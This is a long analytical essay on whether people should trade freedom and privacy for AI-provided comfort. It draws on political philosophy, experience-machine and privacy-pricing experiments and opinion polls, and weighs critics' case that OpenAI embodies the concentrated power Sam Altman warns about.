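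Pettit's critics doubt that unused power makes anyone less free. The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that defining freedom as non-interference can still explain what is wrong with the slave's position, because a master with that much power is likely to interfere eventually. If the master would never interfere, they see little loss of freedom. But even on their view, a good record offers limited protection over a long period. Suppose the company gets a new head every ten years and each has a 5% chance of being abusive. The chance of at least one abusive head within a century is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

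The two accounts therefore give people different reasons to worry about a well-run provider. Carter and Kramer would ask how likely abuse is, and a company could reassure them by behaving well for long enough. Pettit would want customers to have a right to the service that they could enforce against the company in court.

### What privacy protects

Privacy is people's control over who knows what about them, and they can lose it while staying free in both senses. If a stranger secretly watched someone at home for years, but told nobody and had no power over them, the stranger would have wronged them without interfering with or dominating them. People can also have some privacy but very little freedom, as a serf did if his lord took no interest in his thoughts.

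Privacy keeps information away from people who could use it against someone, such as an employer who learns about an illness. It also lets people try out an opinion before they have to defend it. The Wikipedia readers who avoided articles on terrorism seem to have lost that chance. The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that people need privacy to have different kinds of relationships, since they tell a doctor, a friend and a boss different things. An assistant that heard all these conversations would know more about a person than the doctor, the friend or the boss does.

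That knowledge also makes domination easier. A master who reads the slave's diary knows which threats and rewards would work. A company that provided everything for its customers would have more power over them if it also knew everything about them, even if it used the information only to serve them better.

### Would people plug in?

Robert Nozick tested the hedonist's claim that only pleasure matters with a thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, unaware that it wasn't real. If the hedonist were right, everyone would have a good reason to plug in. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers took this as a decisive objection to hedonism.

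Most people do refuse when researchers put it to them this way. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) found that 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) preferred reality. But people may refuse because they dislike giving up the life they have, which psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they had spent their whole lives inside a machine and could now leave it.

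| Researcher | Situation | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Living in reality, offered the machine | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Living in the machine; in reality a prisoner | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Living in the machine; in reality a millionaire artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Choosing for a stranger who has spent half his life in each | About 80 | 55% |

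The prison result by itself proves little, since almost anyone would prefer a pleasant illusion to a maximum-security prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that only 13% of De Brigard's students chose reality, but does not mention that this was the prison version. The Monaco version is stronger evidence, because half the students would have stayed in the machine even though a life of luxury was waiting for them outside. However, De Brigard's groups were very small, and he did not ask them Nozick's original question, so the comparison with the 84% who preferred reality is between different groups of students.

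Leaving the machine would also have meant losing everyone they knew, which is a better reason to stay than habit. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tested how much other people matter. Of 140 Americans, 42% thought they should accept a place in a machine. When he told another 101 that their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% would accept. People who had recently felt depressed were also more willing to plug in, although Weijers tested many possible factors without correcting for how many he tested.

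Weijers tried to remove as many distortions as possible by telling a story about a stranger, Boris, who had enjoyed most of his best experiences in the machine. Support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's version. Removing irrelevant details accounted for 16 of these points, choosing for somebody else for 12, and giving Boris no clear status quo for another 12. Status quo bias therefore explains only part of the resistance.

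In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objected that Boris would also be much happier in the machine, so people who valued reality could still have picked the machine for the extra pleasure. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the lack of an option to answer that the lives were equally good as a serious flaw. But Rowland asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 thought it made no difference. The result is good evidence that people value things other than pleasure, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for reality.

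These experiments are about illusion, whereas people who accepted the comfort-for-freedom trade would still have real friends and children, which could make it easier to accept. When the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people happy without cutting them off from the world, the share who would accept rose from 29% to 53%. On the other hand, when Nozick returned to the machine in 1989, he had "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" provide it, so nobody had to wonder what the owners might do later, which is what Pettit would worry about in an AI company.

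Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has, makes people's reactions to the trade weaker evidence of whether it is worth making. People who recoil from it today may do so partly because they are used to their freedom, while people born into it might defend it because they are used to their comfort. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks such biases undermine the claim that people value reality for its own sake. If he is right, a contented population's refusal to leave would be equally poor evidence that the trade had been worth it.

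### What shoppers and students took for their data

Experiments on privacy are useful because people make real choices with real consequences. For *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein recruited 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh to fill in a short survey in return for a gift card. There was an anonymous $10 card and a $12 card that let the researchers link the shopper's name to how she used it. Some women were given one card and could swap it for the other, while others chose between the two.

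| How the shopper met the choice | Share who took or kept the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| She already had the anonymous card and could swap it | 52.1% |
| She chose freely and read about the anonymous card first | 42.2% |
| She chose freely and read about the $12 card first | 26.7% |
| She already had the $12 card and could swap it | 9.7% |

All these women had the same two options, and to swap they only had to drop one card into a bin and pick up another. Yet those who started with the anonymous card were five times as likely to end up with it as those who started with the other card. In a control group where the anonymous card was also worth more, 95.7% took it, so the shoppers evidently understood what they were choosing. The order in which they read about the cards had a weaker effect, which could more easily be due to chance.

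Acquisti and colleagues put a rough price on anonymity by assuming that women who chose it valued it at exactly $2 and the others at nothing. The average was $1.04 for women who already had privacy and $0.19 for women who would have had to buy it. Many ordinary goods show a similar gap, usually about half as large, because people dislike losing what they have.

The sums were small, the shoppers were all women at one mall, and people probably find researchers less alarming than a government or an insurer. The finding still matters for the trade because it suggests that one loss of privacy could lead to another. People who feel they have little privacy accept a lower price for what remains, and after selling it they feel they have even less. If a company made recording the default, its customers would later seem to mind it very little.

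Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave up their friends' privacy for a similarly small reward. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; results first circulated in 2017) describes an experiment within a project that gave thousands of MIT students digital wallets for bitcoin. When the researchers asked students for their friends' contact details, offering a free pizza sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. Susan Athey said in the World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* (2017) that people generally seem unwilling to make even a small effort to keep their privacy.

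The choice of wallet was just as easy to influence. Students tended to take wallets that appeared early in a randomly ordered list, often against their stated privacy preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made them more willing to give up data. Explaining the privacy trade-offs more fully did not bring their choices closer to those preferences.

People do still care what happens to their data. In experiments reported in *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, people were more reluctant to share information when they were reminded that the recipient would sell it on. Worry about more parties seeing the data did not explain their reluctance. They may have objected to somebody else profiting from it, which is closer to a complaint about power than about secrecy.

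### Whether such choices amount to consent

Consent justifies a trade only if people roughly understand what they are agreeing to, can refuse without ruin, and are giving up something of their own. The students who gave up their friends' email addresses for pizza did not meet the last condition. The same problem arises whenever a user shares a conversation with an AI assistant that includes another person's messages, because that person hasn't agreed to it.

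American privacy law relies heavily on notice and consent. A company tells customers what it will do with their data, and they accept or go elsewhere. Athey and colleagues think these safeguards are unlikely to work, and Acquisti and colleagues doubt that they are enough. If a customer's answer depends on which option the company has already ticked, the company has partly chosen the answer. This is a strong argument for making privacy the default. People who prefer the extra $2 could still take it.

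Defenders of revealed preference can fairly reply that the students may have been quite sensible. An email address is not much of a secret, and they may have thought their friends would like some pizza. In that case, the experiment shows only that people will give up a small piece of privacy for little in return. People pay almost nothing for a glass of water but would pay almost anything to avoid having no water at all, and the same could be true of privacy.

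Even a well-informed choice might not settle the matter. John Stuart Mill, a strong defender of individual choice, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. Few people think a phone contract or a personal AI assistant comes close to this, but an agreement that gave one company permanent control of a country's income, schools and courts would come much closer.

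### What people tell pollsters

Surveys ask people what they want when nothing is at stake. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 61% said they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives, and 73% said they would let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities. Many people evidently want both the help and the control.

In May 2026, Elon University polled American adults on the question closest to the trade. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 64% agreed that "by replacing human beings in most tasks, AI will undermine our sense of purpose". The other 36% preferred a statement that AI would help people find greater purpose by freeing them from most routine tasks. Because the first statement describes AI replacing people in most tasks and the second describes it taking over only routine ones, some respondents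 may have chosen the future they thought more likely rather than the one they thought worse.

The same poll found that 55% were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically, while 15% were. Among AI chatbot users, 39% said they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. The share of adults who had used a chatbot in the past week still rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65%. Either people find the benefits worth the worry or they find it hard to stop, and the poll doesn't show which.

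In polls from the autumn of 2026, Americans wanted more control over AI but didn't want to give it up. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and were hopeful about scientific advances (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Many also expected large benefits (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026), although 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious.

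Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. That fits Pettit's concern with power better than it fits a fear of machines. But voters may not know who should check that power, since Navigator Research found that Americans want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it.

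None of these questions offered people a guaranteed income and good health in return for giving up their say. A fair question would have to specify who would run the system and whether anyone could leave it. Even then, the gift card experiments suggest that the answers would depend on whether respondents imagined starting with the money or with the freedom.

### A choice made for everyone

Individual choices are poor evidence of whether a trade is worth it for a whole society, because what one person gives up can weaken everyone else's position. Suppose that in a country of a million people, each person gains 10 units of well-being by handing their affairs to a company's AI. Each person who does so also makes the company slightly more powerful, which lowers everyone's well-being by 0.00002 units. Anyone deciding alone should accept, because they gain almost the full 10 units. But if all million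 accept, each loses 20 units through the company's power and ends up 10 units worse off than if nobody had accepted. A person who refused while everyone else accepted would be even worse off, losing almost 20 units and gaining nothing.

If the harm to each person were a quarter as large, the total loss would be 5 units and the trade would leave everyone better off. People would make the same individual choices in both cases, so their willingness to hand over their data doesn't show whether the trade is good for them as a group. A vote could help, because voters choose for everyone at once, but a majority that voted for the trade would give up the minority's freedom as well as its own.

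People were much more willing to enter the machine when everyone they loved had already entered it. Similarly, a person whose friends, employer and doctor all relied on one AI system would find it hard to avoid using it. Late adopters might accept the trade because other people's choices had left them with no better option, so their acceptance would not show that they had wanted the change.

A shopper can choose the anonymous card next time, but people who no longer controlled their society's institutions might not be able to reverse the trade. People born later would have had no part in the decision, and judging by De Brigard's students, many of them would also prefer to keep the only life they knew. That is a good reason to wait before giving up anything people can't get back, even if the trade looks attractive.

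However, people who are sick or poor now may not live to benefit from a more careful decision, and it would be too easy for comfortable people to refuse the trade on their behalf. There is therefore little reason to delay a new medicine or a cash payment, which people can accept while keeping their vote, but strong reason to delay any arrangement that would leave them unable to dismiss whoever provides it.

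## The criticism that OpenAI is building what Altman warns of

Altman warned in September of a company that might use extraordinarily powerful AI to press its worldview on everyone, and he has described rivals who would take people's autonomy in return for a comfortable life. His critics answer that OpenAI already fits the description of that company and is moving towards the trade he attributes to his rivals. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, many to discuss their health, work and relationships. OpenAI decides what ChatGPT may answer, who can see the conversations and when to call the police, and it lobbies the legislatures that could overrule those decisions. On this view, the warning presents Anthropic as the danger and OpenAI as the defender of liberty, and draws attention away from the power OpenAI already has.

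Altman wrote that it was important "that the democratic process remains more powerful than companies". Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, responded soon afterwards in *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, an April 2026 Platformer column. He agreed with the statement but argued that OpenAI uses its resources to fight democratic oversight. *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (Aronoff, 2026) argues that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. That is a good reason to judge OpenAI by its products, contracts and lobbying rather than by Altman's interviews.

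### Reactions to "some bad things"

Altman made the October remark that angered critics most when he was asked how OpenAI's approach to safety differs from Anthropic's. He said the world should accept some bad things "for the benefits of this technology and people having the agency". Headlines usually left out the words about agency, which connect the remark to his argument about freedom. Forster (2026) quoted more of the interview in *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*. Altman said he would refuse a guarantee of no major hacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than harm. He also said he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control.

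In the same interview, Altman said some people think AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share the gains. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that he understood the view but called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off". This objection is a milder version of his comparison with well-fed peasants. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules would apply only to the most advanced systems.

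Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a longstanding critic of the industry, paraphrased Altman's message as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* (2026) reported the jibe, which makes a serious point about fairness. Altman compares the total good with the total harm, but the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written scam gets nothing back from OpenAI's profits. Societies usually deal with this by making companies pay for the damage they cause. Altman's position would be easier to defend if OpenAI accepted more of this liability, but the company supported an Illinois bill that would reduce it.

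Kurt Cobb went further in Resilience's *Altman to humanity* (2026), arguing that nobody should keep any product with a nonzero chance of destroying civilisation, however large its benefits. Taken literally, this would rule out almost everything, because nobody can prove a risk is exactly zero. Giving up AI might also carry a small risk, for instance if AI could have helped to stop a pandemic. But Cobb does find a gap in Altman's position, noting that Altman used the word "nonzero" about the risk of civilisational collapse in a *Vanity Fair* interview that month. If Altman refuses catastrophic risk but keeps building, he presumably thinks some chance of it is low enough to accept, and he should explain how low that is and who agreed to it.

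### Assistants, memory and advertising

On 29 September 2026, three days after Geekweek Interia wrote about assistants that record their users' screens, OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, which work differently. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each has its own computer in the cloud and works in the apps the user connects, where it can arrange meetings and travel or debug computer systems, as CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported.

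An agent with access to someone's email and calendar can learn most of what it would from recording their screen, including what other people have written to them in confidence. It can also act on what it learns. An agent that chooses a hotel or drafts a reply makes small decisions for its user all day, and whoever designs the agent influences all of them.

OpenAI's answer is user control. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) promises to "keep important decisions in your hands". Users choose which apps to connect and can write their own rules, and a separate check takes place before a dot acts. These are sensible protections against a dot that misunderstands its instructions or is tricked by an outsider. They do less to limit OpenAI's own power, because the company supplies the agent, its computer and the check. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on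 Dots agents* (2026) noted that the launch came less than a day after OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. Dots run on the older GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI held back a model without slowing the spread of agents into people's private affairs.

Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to draw on a user's past conversations, not just the facts the user asked it to save. Users can turn this off, delete what it has stored or start a temporary chat, but the gift-card experiment at the shopping mall suggests that many will keep whichever setting they start with.

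In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, for users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. Two years earlier Altman had called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a last resort. OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers or appear beside sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and that it would not sell conversations to advertisers. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI that month, argued in the *New York Times* that people had confided in ChatGPT partly because they thought it had nothing to sell them, and that advertising would give the company a growing incentive to use what they had revealed.

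Hitzig's argument can work even if OpenAI has kept these promises. By Pettit's standard of non-domination, a company's promise about its own conduct offers little protection when the company can withdraw it. Altman's change of mind about advertising shows how a company might do so for ordinary commercial reasons. But free access costs money, and advertising is one way to fund a better assistant for people who can't pay. That is a benefit by Altman's standard of spreading AI widely.

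Four Canadian regulators concluded in May 2026 that OpenAI had violated federal and provincial privacy laws when it developed and launched ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026). Those affected may include people who never used the service. The issues in the 128-page report included consent, accuracy and how long OpenAI kept data. The investigation examined early models, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT*. Commissioner Diane McLeod said in a statement from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta that OpenAI "did not appear to turn its mind adequately to privacy compliance". The company began making improvements during the investigation. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* listed further steps due within six months, including clearer data-export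 tools and protection for retired training data. The finding is the critics' strongest evidence because it comes from public authorities after a three-year investigation. It shows that OpenAI neglected privacy, but not that it planned to control anyone.

### Who can obtain the conversations

Courts can order a company that stores conversations to keep them and hand them over. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025, federal magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep chat logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected. Its duty to keep new logs ended that September, but in November Wang ordered it to give the newspaper's lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. District judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

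OpenAI fought these orders in court, so critics can't fairly say it wanted them. It had a selfish reason to fight, since the logs might help prove the case against it, but fighting was also in its users' interests. The dispute shows that a company can't guarantee it will delete data, because a court can order it to keep the data. People who typed something private and then deleted it had no part in the lawsuit and no practical way to object.

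Governments also ask for user data. Under the policy that took effect in January 2026, OpenAI discloses this data only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). In its report on the second half of 2025, OpenAI separated requests for account details, such as names and payment records, from requests for what users had typed or uploaded. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives more recent totals.

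| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Requests that led to disclosure | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content of conversations and files | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

The 62 successful requests for content in late 2025 covered 84 accounts, far fewer than one in a million and nowhere near the scale of a surveillance state. But requests grew from 309 to 794 in six months. The table also leaves out American national security requests, because the law allows OpenAI to report those only as a range, which was 0 to 249 for late 2025.

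Most of the information that OpenAI passes to outsiders about its users comes from its own scanning rather than from government requests. In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearing house for such material, about 160 times the number of government requests in the table for the same months. Few people would object to these reports, but they show that the company already searches what people type and upload for signs of crime. The argument is therefore about which crimes it should look for and how sure it should be before it reports them.

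### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its automated system flagged it. Staff considered telling the police but decided that the account showed no "credible and imminent planning", as OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released the attacker's name.

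According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, about a dozen employees had debated the case, and some of them saw signs of possible violence. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx discussed the investigation at length in his newsletter, Disconnect, and called the company's silence negligence. In his view, AI companies have a duty to identify users who try to do harm, and people who don't want their chats flagged can avoid talking to a chatbot about shooting anyone. Some of OpenAI's other critics make the more usual complaint about surveillance, that the company watches its users too closely.

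British Columbia sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in September. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested the claim. OpenAI said it remained committed to working with governments and police. It had also asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where many witnesses and records are.

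By then, according to O'Leary, OpenAI had already made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a time in the same conversation. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the company would also apply the new standards to old cases, but OpenAI's spokesperson did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

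Looser criteria will flag more people who are planning an attack, but also more who are not. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says current technology can't reliably tell a novelist writing about a murder from someone planning one. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, reports Barez's view that only patterns across several sessions can identify a credible threat. To find such patterns, a company has to keep and connect more of what each user has typed, so a more accurate system would also be more intrusive. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, adds that biased training data could lead the software to flag minority groups more often.

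In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, accepted that reporting the account would have been better in hindsight. But he argued that a legal duty to report would encourage companies to watch everyone more closely, and that the same reasoning would extend to email and cloud documents. He would require companies to publish the standards they use and the number of users they report each year. This seems the best proposal in the debate because it would not reduce users' privacy and would let the public judge a policy that a few employees now apply in private.

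OpenAI's behaviour since the shooting makes its commitment to openness harder to assess. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand over the attacker's conversations. In October OpenAI went to the province's Supreme Court to challenge an order for documents from the provincial privacy commissioner (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). A company should resist official demands that go too far, and some of the documents may contain other people's information, but privacy alone is a weak reason to withhold them from a commissioner whose job is to protect it. OpenAI also has to prepare its defence in the lawsuits.

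### The agreement with the Pentagon

The surveillance state Altman warns of would need a government as well as a company. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the US Defense Department's classified networks, shortly after the department's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its contractual bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said its own agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Critics replied that the contract allowed any lawful use, and that US agencies can legally conduct a great deal of surveillance, including with personal data they buy from brokers.

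Altman conceded within days that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI and the department added stronger terms. The new terms bar intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data, and keep the models from intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency unless both sides agree to a further change. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud on its own terms and keep its security-cleared staff involved.

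With these terms, it would be wrong to say that OpenAI simply agreed to help the government spy on citizens, but weaknesses remain. The word "intentional" may permit surveillance that officials describe as incidental to some other purpose, and people outside the United States get no comparable protection. Public criticism produced the improved terms, which is encouraging, but secrecy limits what the public can criticise. OpenAI published only extracts of the contract, and outsiders can't see how anyone uses a model on a classified network.

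### Lobbying and political money

In his April column, Newton listed several times when OpenAI opposed or tried to weaken AI rules. It lobbied against SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, and pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act. During the debate over SB 53, California's disclosure law, a sheriff's deputy delivered an OpenAI subpoena to the home of a campaigner who supported it. OpenAI was looking for evidence that Elon Musk, who was suing the company, had influenced non-profit groups. The Illinois bill would have protected AI developers from liability for serious harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Platformer described the bill as an example of a company writing rules to limit its own accountability.

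People at the company have also put large sums into elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were among the main founding donors to Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour light national rules and opposes some who have sponsored strict state laws. The Brockmans gave the money personally, and OpenAI has distinguished its own position from theirs. Anthropic, a rival AI company, gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

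Altman offers democratic control as the safeguard against AI companies that become too powerful, but that safeguard weakens when the same companies have a large influence on the rules. Lobbying is still part of democracy, and a company may honestly think a bill is bad. OpenAI has also supported some regulation, including a federal safety framework. At the end of September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, with Brockman representing OpenAI. Voters can't enforce such an agreement, and Tangermann dismissed it as toothless because it was only "morally binding".

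### Iris scans for cryptocurrency

In 2019, Altman also co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, formerly Worldcoin. The project is separate from OpenAI. Its device, a metal ball called the Orb, photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code, which shows that the person is human and has not registered before. The company argues that people will need such proof online once AI can imitate anyone. Critics point out that OpenAI helps to create that problem.

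In many countries, people who agreed to a scan received cryptocurrency. This is the closest thing in Altman's career to the trade of freedom for comfort, because people got a small material reward for giving up personal data they can't change. Brazil's data protection authority banned the payments in January 2025 because money could keep poor people from consenting freely. Spain and Hong Kong had ordered the scanning to stop in 2024, and a Kenyan court told the company in May 2025 to delete the data it collected there.

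World's defence is partly technical. By default the Orb deletes the photographs, and the company splits each iris code into encrypted fragments held by separate organisations, so that none of them can rebuild it alone. World also lets people prove they are human without giving their name, which could protect privacy better than showing a passport to a website. If the system works as described, a leak would do much less harm than people might expect from iris data. The regulators' objections about payment and consent would still apply, because encryption doesn't affect why somebody agreed to the scan.

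### A legal privilege for conversations with AI

Altman's proposal for an AI privilege is the best evidence that he cares about privacy. A legal privilege prevents a court from forcing people to reveal certain confidential conversations, such as those with their lawyer. Altman raised the idea in June 2025, during the dispute over the *New York Times* order, and explained it on Theo Von's podcast the next month. He said that young people in particular use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, but that the law protecting what they tell a human therapist does not cover what they tell an AI. He called it "very screwed up" that a lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce those conversations.

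The proposal would have protected the people whose deleted chats OpenAI had to keep. It would also have helped OpenAI, because plaintiffs who can't see the logs have a harder time proving their case. Because it covers only what courts and officials can demand, it would not stop the company from reading conversations, training on them or using them to choose advertisements.

Therapists accept duties in return for confidentiality. They need a licence, which they can lose, and in many places they must warn the likely victim of a credible threat. Kitson cites Chinmayi Sharma's point that AI companies lack both the training and the professional accountability. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, says the duty to warn depends on a "special relationship" that a chatbot does not have with its user. A privilege would treat them as if they had one. OpenAI would then find it hard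 to claim a therapist's confidentiality without also accepting the duty to warn, which is the issue in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

OpenAI also addresses freedom in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which has listed human agency among its values since October 2026. A model that aims to support its user's own decisions should be less likely to produce the dependence that Altman described in 2025. Critics can also quote the document when a product falls short of it. But OpenAI writes, interprets and can revise the Model Spec, so it expresses an intention and gives users no enforceable rights.

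### Altman's interest and the truth of the warning

Altman has a commercial interest in the warning. In April, four months before the Senra interview, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote in a memo to staff that Anthropic's story was built on "the idea that a small group of elites should control AI", and predicted that OpenAI's positive message would win. Anthropic's most recently reported annualised revenue was $30 billion and OpenAI's was $25 billion, and both companies were considering going public. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said its leaders should "stop caricaturing Anthropic" when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety.

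The memo shows that the argument about liberty served as a sales message before it made headlines in September. It doesn't show that Altman is insincere, because people often believe what suits them. He also worded the warning so that it covers his own company.

Altman's warning helps his company whether or not it is true, which makes it weaker evidence but doesn't make it false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that concentrated AI power is a grave danger, and that Altman would be 90% likely to warn of it if it were real and 80% likely if it were not. Hearing the warning should then raise their estimate only to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why his warning should hardly change anyone's mind in either direction. The case that the danger is real has to rest on other evidence, such as who owns the computing power and what Chinese authorities have done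 with facial recognition.

OpenAI's record mostly supports Altman's warning. Critics who object to its stored conversations, its Pentagon contract and its influence on legislation are objecting to concentrated power, so they can't consistently dismiss the danger as marketing. Their evidence undermines Altman's suggestion that the danger lies mainly with his more cautious rivals, but it doesn't show that OpenAI is the worst offender, since Anthropic, Google and Meta also hold large amounts of personal data and lobby governments.

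OpenAI could make its position more convincing by accepting limits that work against its interests. Altman took one such step in September, when he said outside testers would have the same access as OpenAI's staff. The company could also publish how many users it reports to the police, store private conversations in a form its employees can't read, and support a law that lets courts punish it for breaking its promises about data. Making conversations unreadable to employees would make it harder to spot the next attacker, so even a company that meant everything Altman says about freedom would have to decide how much safety to give up for it.
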